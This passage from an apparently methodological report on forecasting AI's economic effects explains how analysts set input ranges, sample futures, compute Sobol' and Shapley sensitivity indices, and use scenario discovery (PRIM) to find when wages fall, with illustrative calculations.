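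Set C has the advantage of coming from thousands of people, but it also has several weaknesses. The survey asked each respondent about either 2027 or 2030, chosen at random, and the ranges use only the answers about 2030. To measure exposure, it asked which of eight tasks AI would do as well as a skilled professional by that year, from writing routine business emails to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The upper end of the range is 0.59, the exposure Korinek and colleagues assign to an answer that includes all eight tasks. At least a quarter of respondents therefore gave the highest answer the question allowed, and the upper end reflects how the answers were converted as much as what respondents believed.

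In response to another question in the same survey, cognitive workers typically said that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 percent of their own working hours by 2030, far less than the 71 percent implied by the eight-task list. Using 27 percent would put exposure at about 0.17, lower than in the modest scenario.

The question used to estimate the gain per task asked how long a task well suited to today's AI takes with and without it, rather than how much time AI would save in 2030. About 30 percent of respondents saw no saving, while 49 percent thought AI at least halved the time. These answers are weak evidence about future tools, and AI probably saves more time on a task well suited to it than it will on most of the work it is used for.

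### What surveys of experts add

Most expert surveys ask about results such as GDP growth, so they are better for checking a range than for setting one. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist expects TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year up to 2030, against about 1.0 percent recently. If AI accounts for the difference, its contribution is close to the modest scenario's 0.12 percentage points. If AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expect TFP growth of 2.0 percent. That puts AI's contribution at about one point a year, between the substantial scenario (0.51) and the extreme one (2.10).

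This is a weak reason to lower the top of set B. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The researchers also acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data that the survey displayed prominently. More importantly, an analyst who uses the spread of experts' best guesses as the range leaves out most of the uncertainty that those experts report. Differences between economists made up only about 16 percent of the variance in their GDP forecasts for 2030, and the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

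One question does concern an input, the share of working hours in which AI assists. Economists expect this share to be 8.0 percent in 2030 if progress is slow and 24.2 percent if it is rapid. The nearest equivalent in the model is exposure multiplied by adoption, which is 4 percent in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one, so set B is a little wider at both ends. The two measures are only loosely comparable, since Karger and colleagues' starting figure for 2024 is 3.35 percent of hours, while Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026 multiply to only 1.4 percent of tasks. An hour may count as assisted even if AI did a small part of the work in it.

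Mainstream forecasters expect no break in trend. The 32 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) predict growth of 2.1 to 2.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2029. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), a blog post on a December poll of macroeconomists, reports that they think a recession is unlikely soon but name a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next one. Sets A, B and C all omit this risk, and none of the inputs in the table can produce such a collapse. An analyst who wants a plausible range for GDP in 2030, and not only for AI's effect on productivity, needs to add an input for investment.

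### What the 2026 data can and cannot rule out

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) review the evidence up to about June. They report that AI use is growing fast, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They judge the effects on jobs and productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes.

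Business leaders report much the same. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, on average. Employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent, so the two groups disagree about the direction of the effect.

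These findings exclude futures in which AI already does a large part of the economy's work. The readings for mid-2026 also suggest a floor for 2030, since exposure below 0.14 or adoption below 0.10 would mean people had given up some of their current uses of AI. The upper ends of the ranges are harder to set. In an illustrative calculation with Korinek and colleagues' growth curves, adoption in mid-2027 is 12 percent in the modest scenario, 16 percent in the substantial scenario and 19 percent in the extreme scenario.

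Surveys of AI use cannot yet resolve gaps of that size. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms use AI, or 32 percent if larger employers are given more weight, while Yotzov and colleagues found 69 percent in the four countries they surveyed. Neither survey measures adoption as the model defines it, and the difference can be large. More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey use AI regularly, yet average use is only 1.5 hours a week.

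### Inputs that rise and fall together

Capability and adoption probably rise together, because better tools attract more users. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey evidently expect this, because their forecast for AI-assisted hours triples between slow and rapid progress. But neither input determines the other. Lee stresses that capability does not imply adoption, which also depends on costs, data, management and whether workers accept the tools. Labour shortages and rising wages can speed up adoption too, so in a model that treats adoption as an input, one of the results would partly determine one of the inputs.

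Treating linked inputs as independent makes extreme outcomes look rarer than they are. Suppose exposure is either 0.2 or 0.5 and adoption is either 0.2 or 0.6, with even odds in each case. If the two are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that AI does 30 percent of the economy's work, and the average over all four combinations is 14 percent. If they always move together, that chance rises to one in two and the average to 17 percent. Assuming independence also fills the table of model runs with combinations that hardly anyone believes in, such as very capable AI that almost nobody uses.

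Some inputs move in opposite directions. Lee points out that firms use AI first where they expect the highest returns. If so, wider adoption brings in work where AI helps less, and the average gain per task falls. That would make the top of set B, where exposure, adoption and gain are all high, less likely.

The survey of US adults allows a rough check on how much this matters. In a quarter of Korinek and colleagues' runs using individual respondents' answers, GDP in 2030 was more than 19 percent above its path without AI. If exposure, adoption and gain are each set at the value that a quarter of respondents exceeded, the figure is about 41 percent, in an illustrative calculation that assumes full employment and the median answer on automation. Few respondents are that optimistic about all three at once. But their answers reflect their beliefs, and the three inputs may be related differently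 in the economy.

An analyst can draw a value for the pace of AI progress first, then let exposure and adoption depend on it, with some random variation. The strength of this link is unknown, so it becomes another uncertain input. The simplest check is to run the analysis once with independent inputs and once with strongly linked ones, and see whether the conclusion changes.

### How analysts draw futures from the ranges

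Once the ranges are set, the analyst has to pick particular futures from them. One method is a grid, which runs the model on every combination of a few evenly spaced values of each input. This works for two or three inputs, but ten values for each of the seven inputs that differ between the scenarios would take ten million runs.

Random draws avoid this because the analyst can choose the number of runs regardless of how many inputs there are. But random points clump and leave gaps. If an analyst divides an input's range into ten equal slices and draws ten values at random, an average of three or four slices will be empty.

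Latin hypercube sampling removes the gaps. For four futures, the analyst cuts each range into four equal slices, draws one value from every slice, and then combines the values of different inputs at random. With the ranges of set B and a labour share of 0.6, the result might be:

| Future | Exposure | Adoption | Gain per task | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 3.4% |
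| 3 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 5.9% |

Each column covers its whole range, but the results run only from 3.2 to 5.9 percent, while the possible results under set B run from 0.7 to 14.4 percent. Four futures are far too few to include the rare combinations in which every input is high or every input is low, so analysts use hundreds or thousands.

A Latin hypercube of 100 futures is awkward to extend to 150, because each input's range has to be divided into new slices. Low-discrepancy sequences, such as the Sobol' sequence, avoid this problem because each new point falls in a gap between earlier ones. For exposure, the first values might be 0.35, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.2375, and the other inputs fill their gaps in a different order. The analyst can add points until the results stop changing much.

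All these methods usually space values evenly, which is also a choice. Even spacing over set C's range for the gain per task puts half the futures above 0.56, while making each value a fixed multiple of the one before puts half above 0.30. The median respondent's answer was 0.44.

### Do wide ranges make every conclusion empty?

One objection is that if exposure, adoption and gain can each take almost any value, so can the result, and the analyst has learned nothing. Set C seems to support this, since its highest result is 93 times its lowest.

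But the equations still restrict which results can go with which inputs. Within set B, the formula gives an AI-driven TFP gain of more than 10 percent by 2030 only if exposure is above 0.35, adoption is above 0.42 and the gain per task is above 0.56, a cost saving of at least 43 percent. (This calculation is also illustrative. Each threshold assumes that the other two inputs are at their highest, so most combinations that produce such a gain have higher values.) A forecaster who expects adoption to stay below 40 percent can consistently expect a 10 percent TFP gain only by going outside set B for another input. The wide ranges make this conclusion stronger, because it holds for every combination inside them.

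The objection is fair when an analyst widens a range just to be safe. Extending the range to include adoption of 0.9 by 2030 adds thousands of futures, which only obscure the rest if nobody would defend that figure. It helps to record the evidence for each end of each range, or who considers that value plausible. Readers who disagree can then change that one number and rerun the analysis.

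## Variance-based sensitivity analysis: which assumptions drive the result

Once the ranges are set, an analyst can ask which inputs cause most of the spread in the result. The most common way to find out is to change one input, hold the others at their baseline values and see how far the result moves. This one-at-a-time analysis is quick and easy to explain, but it cannot show what happens when several inputs change together. In variance-based sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies all the inputs at once and works out how much of the spread each one accounts for.

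### What one-at-a-time analysis misses

The share of the economy's work that people do with AI is exposure multiplied by adoption. Take again the case in which exposure is either 0.2 or 0.5 and adoption is either 0.2 or 0.6. That gives four futures:

| | Adoption 0.2 | Adoption 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure 0.2 | 4% | 12% |
| Exposure 0.5 | 10% | 30% |

Starting from 4 percent, raising exposure alone adds 6 points and raising adoption alone adds 8. Raising both gives 30 percent, 12 points more than the 18 percent obtained by adding the separate effects to the baseline. The extra 12 points are an interaction, an effect that appears only when both inputs change. The effect of exposure therefore depends on the baseline. Starting from 30 percent, with both inputs high, lowering exposure takes away 18 points, three times what raising it added when both were low.

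In extreme cases, an input that explains none of the variance by itself can still matter through an interaction. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis in Epidemic Modelling using Polynomial Chaos* (2021) gives the example of two inputs multiplied together, whose interaction explains all of the variance. This happens only if both inputs average zero. Exposure and adoption are never negative, so their interaction explains much less.

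One-at-a-time analysis also explores very little of the parameter space when there are many inputs. If every input's range is rescaled to the same length, the possible futures fill a box. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time stays within the largest ball that fits in the box. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that covers 79 percent of a square. With the seven inputs that differ between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, it fills less than 4 percent of the box.

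One-at-a-time analysis is still the usual method. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers on real options, a way of valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Most of the papers relied on one-at-a-time analysis, even though it misses interactions as basic as the one between quantity and price. Fewer than 1 percent of publications in the field mention, in their title, abstract or keywords, methods that vary all inputs together.

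Research on AI and work also tends to vary only one or two assumptions at a time. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) separately tests two parameters of a simulated labour market: the pay rise workers get for upgrading their skills and the chance that a jobseeker finds work. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) varies the parameters of its adoption curve one by one. The ranking of occupations by risk stays the same under every change, but the timing and scale of displacement depend heavily on how steep the curve is. *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (2026) varies the productivity gain of digital suppliers, from 10 to 40 percent, and how easily firms substitute between inputs to production. It changes these two parameters together on a grid and holds all others fixed. The effects generally grow with both.

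A forecast can depend more on the inputs it holds fixed than on the one it updates. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the productivity formula to the next ten years and updates only the gain per task, to 175.1 percent. It keeps exposure at 19.9 percent and the labour share at 57 percent, which gives a product of about 20 percent. The formula has no term for adoption, so the result assumes that firms will use AI for every exposed task. An adoption share of 0.4 would cut it to 8 percent. The 175.1 percent must also be a rise in output per worker rather than a fall in costs, since no cost can fall by more than 100 percent. The formula needs large changes to be expressed in logarithms, and a 175.1 percent rise is 1.01 on that scale, which would reduce the result to about 11 percent even with full adoption.

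### The first-order and total-effect indices

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance of the results from their mean. If the four futures in the table are equally likely, their mean is 14 percent and they lie 10, 4, 2 and 16 points away from it. The squares are 100, 16, 4 and 256, so the variance is 94.

Sobol' indices divide this variance among the inputs. They are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', who also devised the low-discrepancy sequence that analysts use to draw futures. The first-order index measures what an input does by itself:

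first-order index of Xᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, Xᵢ is the input, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when Xᵢ is fixed and the other inputs vary. If that average changes a lot with Xᵢ, the index is high. In the example, AI does 8 percent of the work on average when exposure is low and 20 percent when it is high. Both averages are 6 points from the overall mean, so their variance is 36, and the first-order index of exposure is 36/94, or 38 percent. The averages for low and high adoption are 7 and 21 percent, so the index of adoption is 49/94, or 52 percent. The remaining 10 percent of the variance comes from the interaction between exposure and adoption.

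The total-effect index includes the interactions:

total-effect index of Xᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. The analyst fixes these inputs, measures the variance that remains in the result, and averages it over all the values they could take. With adoption fixed at 0.2, AI does either 4 or 10 percent of the work, a variance of 9. With adoption fixed at 0.6, it does either 12 or 30 percent, a variance of 81. The average is 45, and dividing it by the total variance gives exposure a total-effect index of 48 percent. The index for adoption is 62 percent. The two add up to 110 percent because both include the interaction between exposure and adoption.

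The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if analysts learned an input's true value, so it helps them decide what to research. If an input's total-effect index is close to zero, they can fix that input anywhere in its range with little effect on the spread of results. A low first-order index isn't enough to justify this, since the input may still matter in combination with others.

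### How analysts estimate the indices

For most models no one can work out these averages exactly, so analysts estimate them from model runs. The standard method takes four steps:

1. Draw two independent tables of futures, A and B, each with N rows and one column for each of the k inputs.
2. For each input, copy table A and replace that input's column with the same column from table B. This gives k further tables.
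3. Run the model on every row of every table, which takes N × (k + 2) runs.
4. Compare the results row by row.

Suppose a row of table A has exposure 0.24, adoption 0.45 and a gain per task of 0.49, and the same row of table B has 0.39, 0.55 and 0.36. The productivity formula, with a labour share of 0.6, gives 3.2 percent for the first row and 4.6 percent for the second. The row with exposure swapped is 0.39, 0.45 and 0.49, and gives 5.2 percent. It differs from the row in table A only in exposure, so exposure alone caused the change from 3.2 to 5.2. Averaging the squares of such changes over all rows and halving the average gives the numerator of the total-effect index. (Two independent draws differ, in squared terms, by twice the variance on average.)

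The first-order index compares the swapped row with the row in table B, which has only the exposure value in common with it. If their results tend to be high or low together, exposure must be the reason. The analyst therefore multiplies each result from table B by the change that the swap caused, then averages these products to get the numerator.

With 8 inputs and N = 1,024, the method takes 1,024 × (8 + 2) = 10,240 runs. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, used N = 512 for 10 inputs in a simulation of tumour growth, which took 6,144 runs. The 10,240 runs would take less than three hours at one second each, but 71 days at ten minutes each.

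The indices are estimated from a sample, so they contain error. With ordinary random draws, halving the error takes four times as many rows. Small indices are the hardest to estimate, and with too few runs some come out negative. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, tested a model with 1,000 inputs, of which 990 had almost no influence. With 1,000 samples, the estimated first-order indices added up to far more than 100 percent, which is impossible for the true values when inputs are independent. Analysts therefore usually report an interval for each index, for example by recalculating it many times from random resamples of the rows.

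Portone and colleagues also describe how to estimate first-order indices from existing runs. The analyst sorts the runs into bins by the value of one input and measures how much the results vary within each bin. If the results vary much less within bins than overall, that input explains much of the spread. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but the choice of bins can bias the estimates even in large samples. The method also works poorly for total-effect indices. An analyst could try it on the 3,259 runs that Korinek and colleagues made using individual survey respondents' answers.

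### Emulators and screening

When a model is slow, analysts often replace it with an emulator, a statistical approximation that they fit to a modest number of runs and can then evaluate almost instantly. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tested this on a ten-input model of how metals deform. Sensitivity indices from an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs matched those from two million runs of the model itself. Estimating the indices directly from about 1,000 model runs was unreliable. One common type of emulator, the Gaussian process, needs roughly 10 to 100 runs per input.

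Economists have begun to use emulators in this way. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes how to fit a Gaussian process to a climate-economy model's estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of emissions. The emulator also provides a measure of uncertainty for each prediction, so the analyst can add runs of the full model where that uncertainty is greatest.

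For models with many inputs, analysts can start with screening, which takes fewer runs than a full variance-based analysis. In the Morris method, the analyst repeats a one-at-a-time analysis from many random starting points. With 8 inputs and 20 starting points, this takes 180 runs. The analyst can then fix the inputs that barely change the result from any starting point. Rohr and Nardini warn that the method can mislead in complex models because it doesn't measure interactions. If an input's effect varies a lot between starting points, that is at most a hint that the input interacts with others or that its effect is nonlinear.

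Simple statistical shortcuts can also miss interactions between inputs. In *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026), a linear analysis of an ecological simulation explained only 12.9 percent of the variation in outcomes. Interactions between pairs of inputs accounted for 55 percent of the variance, according to Sobol' indices computed from an emulator. The 55 percent is approximate because the emulator predicted the outcome correctly in about 80 percent of cases.

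### Three sets of ranges give three different answers

The productivity formula is simple enough to need no simulation. It multiplies the labour share, exposure, adoption and the gain per task, and for a product of independent inputs the first-order index is

c(i) / (Π(1 + c) − 1)

where c is an input's squared coefficient of variation, meaning its variance divided by the square of its mean. Π(1 + c) is what results from adding 1 to each input's c and multiplying the sums together. The formula works because, once one input is known, the average result is that input times the means of the others. The input's relative spread therefore passes unchanged into the result. The denominator is the squared coefficient of variation of the whole product.

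If every value in a range is equally likely, c = (high − low)² / (3 × (high + low)²). In set B, which spans the modest to extreme scenarios, this gives:

- exposure, 0.20 to 0.50: 0.30² / (3 × 0.70²) = 0.0612
- adoption, 0.20 to 0.60: 0.40² / (3 × 0.80²) = 0.0833
- gain per task, 0.30 to 0.80: 0.50² / (3 × 1.10²) = 0.0689

The denominator is 1.0612 × 1.0833 × 1.0689 − 1 = 0.2288. Dividing 0.0612 by this gives 27 percent for exposure, and the same step gives 36 percent for adoption and 30 percent for the gain per task. The remaining 7 percent comes from interactions.

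The next table shows the same calculation for set A, from the two 2024 papers, and set C, from the middle half of US adults. All the figures are illustrative and do not come from the papers that supplied the ranges.

| First-order index | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | **57%** | 27% | 19% |
| Adoption (in set A, the share profitable to automate) | 31% | **36%** | 17% |
| Gain per task (in set A, the cost saving) | 9% | 30% | **54%** |
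| Labour share | under 1% | fixed | fixed |
| Interactions | 4% | 7% | 10% |

The formula is the same for all three sets, but the most important input is different in each. Because c depends only on the ratio between the top and bottom of an input's range, the input with the largest ratio always ranks first. In set A, exposure triples from the bottom of its range to the top, while the profitable share roughly doubles. In set B, adoption triples and the other two inputs rise by a little less. In set C, the gain per task rises more than elevenfold, from 0.09 to 1.02.

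Converting set A's cost saving to logarithms, as in the other two sets, would raise its figure for the gain from 9 to 12 percent and leave the ranking unchanged.

### Reading a large index

Because the ranges have so much influence, an index describes the model and the ranges together. "Adoption drives the forecast" is true of this formula with set B but not with set C. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) points out that analysts must choose a probability distribution for every input, and that the indices are useful only if they change little under other reasonable choices. This is a problem under deep uncertainty, where nobody knows the right distribution. Even the spacing of values matters. If successive values in set C differ by a fixed ratio instead of a fixed amount, the index for the gain per task rises from 54 to 62 percent.

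Assuming that all inputs are equally uncertain does not avoid the problem. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of companies' use of language models, gives its uncertain inputs equal coefficients of variation because there is no evidence about which are more uncertain. This is a reasonable way to avoid false precision when estimating the spread of returns. In a model that simply multiplies its inputs, however, this assumption alone would make them all equally important.

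An input that the analyst holds fixed has an index of zero, however much it affects the result. The labour share is fixed in set B, so it accounts for none of the variance there, although every result is proportional to it.

An input can have a large index even if it is well measured. If a result depends on the cube of an input, for example, a 10 percent error in the input becomes a 33 percent error in the result. An input can also be very uncertain and have hardly any effect on the result.

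A large index also does not mean that a government can change the input. Public agencies can affect adoption through their own purchases of AI and through rules on its use in medicine or law. The gain per task has an index of 54 percent in set C, but it depends much more on what AI developers achieve. A government deciding where to act needs to know how far each policy would move an input and at what cost, which the indices do not include.

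The indices also differ from one result to another. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the net loss of work for people is roughly exposure × adoption × automation share × (1 − new-task ratio). Because this is also a product, the same formula applies. In an illustrative calculation using the ranges from the modest to the extreme scenario, adoption accounts for 37 percent of the variance, exposure for 27 percent, the new-task ratio for 16 percent and the automation share for 12 percent. The gain per task, which accounts for 30 percent of the variance in productivity, has no effect on this result. Debates about whether AI will make the country richer and debates about whether it will displace workers therefore need evidence on partly different inputs.

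Finally, learning the true value of the top input may reduce uncertainty less than its index suggests, because the index is a share of variance, which is in squared units. In set B, knowing adoption in 2030 exactly would remove 36 percent of the variance on average, but the standard deviation of the productivity gain would fall only from 2.2 to about 1.8 percentage points.

### Published applications

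In work on AI, the clearest published example concerns the value of companies. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, scores how far a firm's use of AI falls short of what its industry could achieve. He then converts the gap into a financial return, the gain in the firm's value relative to the cost of introducing AI. First-order indices show what drives the estimated return:

| Input | Share of variance |
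|---|---|
| Exit multiple (the firm's sale price relative to its yearly earnings) | 50% |
| Capture rate (how much of the potential gain the firm obtains) | 44% |
| Feasibility of carrying out the change | 5% |
| Cost of introducing AI | 1% |
| The gap score itself | under 1% |

Two valuation assumptions therefore account for about 94 percent of the variance, while the AI score the index is named after accounts for almost none. An investor who disputes one of these estimates would do better to examine the exit multiple than the firm's AI score.

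Barr also uses the result to explain why, across 14 companies, a wider gap did not reliably go with a higher return. The indices only weakly support this explanation, because his summary of sensitivity results is mostly for one representative firm, an industrial distributor, and uncertainty about one firm's gap can be small even if gaps differ widely between firms.

The same summary includes one-at-a-time results that are hard to reconcile with the indices. Moving the exit multiple from 8 to 16 changes the return by up to 42 percent, and moving the cost by 30 percent either way changes it by up to 23 percent. Because variance scales with the square of the swing, these swings would make the cost's index very roughly 30 percent as large as the exit multiple's, not one fiftieth. The two analyses probably used different input ranges.

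*Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) calculates sensitivity indices for DICE, a well-known climate-economy model that links economic growth, emissions and warming. It treats five inputs as uncertain: productivity growth, the carbon intensity of output, the sensitivity of temperature to carbon dioxide, the economic damage from warming, and a coefficient of the carbon cycle. Productivity growth explains practically all the variance in world output in 2100 but none of the variance in the social cost of carbon in 2020, where the damage coefficient accounts for 55 percent and temperature sensitivity for 37 percent. Carbon intensity has a total-effect index of about 1 percent or less for every result, so the researchers suggest it could be left out.

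The shares also change over time. Productivity's share of the variance in the social cost of carbon rises from zero in 2020 to about 25 percent in 2150, because small differences in growth accumulate. The first-order indices for emissions sum to over 95 percent in 2020 but just under 40 percent in 2150, as interactions between inputs account for more of the variance. Similarly, a ranking of the inputs to an AI forecast for 2030 may not hold for 2040.

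Few sensitivity indices have been published for macroeconomic models of AI, and simpler tests are more common. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) varies each of six parameters across its range and reports how much the results change. The labour share changes only modestly, but the unemployment rate changes by more than 20 percentage points when one parameter, the extent to which automation reduces employment and not only wages, goes from 0.1 to 0.5. This parameter also has the least evidence behind it, so the paper reports unemployment as a range.

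Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, varied all the inputs at once in a model where automation and the growth of knowledge affect each other. He ran 500 simulations across the ranges of 13 parameters, fitted an emulator to the runs that settled to stable values, and ranked the inputs by how much they improved its predictions. Wages depended on many parameters, mostly related to the accumulation of knowledge, while the labour share depended mainly on capital per worker. Tritsaris concludes that policy could influence wages and the labour share largely separately. These importance scores are not shares of variance, and leaving out the runs that did not settle may have removed some of the more extreme futures.

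### Why economists rarely report this uncertainty

The scarcity of such studies reflects a wider habit in economics. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) examines models of how people make decisions about work and education, which economists use to predict the effects of untried policies. Researchers estimate the parameters from data and then usually treat the estimates as the true values. A 2011 handbook chapter reported no applied study that gave the distribution of its policy predictions, and Eisenhauer and colleagues knew of none more than a decade later.

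They show why this matters with an invented example in which the results of two policies depend on a single parameter. At the parameter's best estimate, 3, both policies achieve the same result, about 20. But the data are compatible with values from 1.76 to 4.23, and over that range the first policy's result runs from about 6 to 69 and the second's from 16 to 24. An analyst who used only the best estimate would call the policies equally good.

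Eisenhauer and colleagues then re-estimated an influential 1997 model of young men's careers on the original data. They reproduced its main findings but found considerable uncertainty in the predicted effect of a tuition subsidy on years of schooling. Economists rarely check for such uncertainty, partly because of the computing time. Solving such a model once often takes several minutes, and estimating it requires solving it thousands of times.

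Eisenhauer and colleagues can take their input ranges from statistical estimates, but ranges for AI in 2030 have to come from judgement. This makes it even more important to publish the ranges with the sensitivity indices.

### Dependent inputs and skewed results

The standard indices rely on the inputs being independent, and capability and adoption probably are not. Suppose exposure and adoption always rise and fall together. Knowing either one is then enough to determine the result, so both first-order indices are 100 percent. Both total-effect indices are zero, because with one input fixed the other cannot vary. Neither set of indices divides the variance sensibly between the inputs.

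Shapley effects are the usual remedy. They adapt a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one at a time, records how much more of the variance each one explains, and averages the results over every possible order. In the example above, whichever input is learned first explains all the variance. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets 50 percent.

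Shapley effects always add up to the whole variance, even when inputs depend on each other, as Francom and Nachtsheim explain. When inputs are independent, Shapley effects divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. In an illustrative calculation for set B, exposure receives 29 percent of the variance, adoption 39 percent and the gain per task 32 percent. The main drawbacks are the computing time and that an input that doesn't appear in the equations can receive a share if it moves together with one that does.

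Variance is also a poor summary of results that include a few extreme values, because it squares distances from the mean. In the table of four futures, the future in which AI does 30 percent of the work accounts for 68 percent of the variance. The indices therefore mostly reflect what separates that future from the other three.

Taking the logarithm of the result reduces this effect and turns the productivity formula into a sum, which has no interactions. In set C, the index for the gain per task then rises from 54 to 68 percent, because proportional differences among low results now count as much as those among high ones. For skewed results, Kozlova and Yeomans recommend measuring how much the entire distribution of results changes when one input is fixed. This measure doesn't rely on variance, but it is a statistical distance, which is harder to interpret than a percentage.

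None of these measures shows whether an input raises or lowers the result, but plotting the average result against each input can. An average over the whole parameter space can still hide a region where the outcome is quite different. Rohr and Nardini note that Sobol' indices cannot identify such regions, so someone who wants to know under what conditions wages would fall below a given level needs scenario discovery.

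## Scenario discovery: the conditions under which wages fall

The average wage rises in all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, but their model can also produce a fall. Scenario discovery is a way to find the combinations of inputs that lead to one. The analyst runs the model across the whole parameter space, marks the futures in which wages fall, and searches for a short description that fits most of those futures and few others.

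### Starting from the outcome

In traditional scenario planning, planners begin by choosing scenarios with qualitative methods (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*). A planning team might list the main uncertainties, pick two or three that seem most important, and write a story for each combination. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, object that this discards combinations before anyone has seen what they lead to. They also cite reviews finding that past exercises tended to miss surprises and ran into trouble when participants had conflicting interests.

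RAND researchers developed scenario discovery in the early 2000s as an alternative (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*). The analyst narrows the list of uncertainties only after running the model. The resulting scenario is a region of the parameter space that contains many futures, whereas the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios are each a single set of assumptions.

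Two numbers describe how well a region fits:

coverage = futures of interest inside the region / all futures of interest

density = futures of interest inside the region / all futures inside the region

Increasing coverage usually lowers density. The whole parameter space has a coverage of 100 percent but may have a very low density, while a region drawn tightly around one future of interest has a density of 100 percent and almost no coverage. A region also has to be simple. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, asks whether the number of scenarios and driving forces is small enough to understand. There is no agreed measure of simplicity, so analysts usually count the inputs that the region's description restricts. Ter Horst and colleagues report a rule of thumb of at most three or four regions, each involving two or three uncertainties.

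### How the patient rule induction method works

Most analysts search for these regions with the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM describes a region as a box, defined by lower and upper limits on some of the inputs.

1. Run the model and mark every future in which the outcome of interest occurs.
2. Start with a box that contains all the futures.
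3. For each input, consider removing a thin slice of futures from the top of its range or from the bottom.
4. Remove the slice that raises density the most. Many versions divide the rise in density by the number of futures removed, so that large slices have no unfair advantage.
5. Repeat until the box is small, recording coverage and density each time. Then check whether adding a slice back would improve the result.
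6. Choose one box from the recorded sequence.
7. Test whether each limit matters, and drop those that don't.

The method is "patient" because a slice typically holds only 5 or 10 percent of the remaining futures, so one poor choice does little damage. A computer does everything except step 6, where the analyst decides how much coverage to give up for higher density.

### When does AI lower the average wage?

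In their model's full-employment version, Korinek and colleagues derive a condition for AI to raise the average wage above the path it would have followed without AI. The capital supply elasticity has to exceed

(1/0.6) × [0.4 − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ)/a − (1 − σ))]

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ψ the automation share, ρ the new-task ratio and a the gain per task in logs. The 0.6 and 0.4 are the shares of labour and capital in income before AI. If σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.25, this simplifies to

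[ψ × (0.75/a − 0.5) − 0.1] / 0.6

With a gain of 0.30 and an automation share of 0.75, for example, 0.75/0.30 is 2.5. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 2, multiplying by 0.75 gives 1.5, subtracting 0.1 leaves 1.4, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.33. The average wage falls if the capital supply elasticity is lower than that. The thresholds for three gains and three automation shares are:

| Gain per task | Automation share 0.5 | Automation share 0.75 | Automation share 0.9 |
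|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Combining these nine cases with capital supply elasticities of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 gives 36 futures. The grid and the calculations that follow are illustrative and do not come from the paper. The average wage falls in 13 of these futures, or 36 percent.

Removing the futures with a gain of 0.80 leaves 24 and raises the density to 54 percent. The next best choice, removing an elasticity of 3, would raise it only to 48 percent, and removing the lowest automation share to 42 percent. The other three possible slices would lower it. PRIM therefore removes the gain of 0.80 first and continues in the same way:

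| Slice removed | Futures left | Wage falls in | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 13 | 36% | 100% |
| Gain per task of 0.80 | 24 | 13 | 54% | 100% |
| Elasticity of 3 | 18 | 13 | 72% | 100% |
| Elasticity of 2 | 12 | 11 | 92% | 85% |
| Automation share of 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 62% |

The first two cuts remove only futures in which the wage rises. The third removes two futures in which it falls, and the fourth removes three more. Each cut removes a much larger share of the futures than it would in a real application because each input takes only three or four values.

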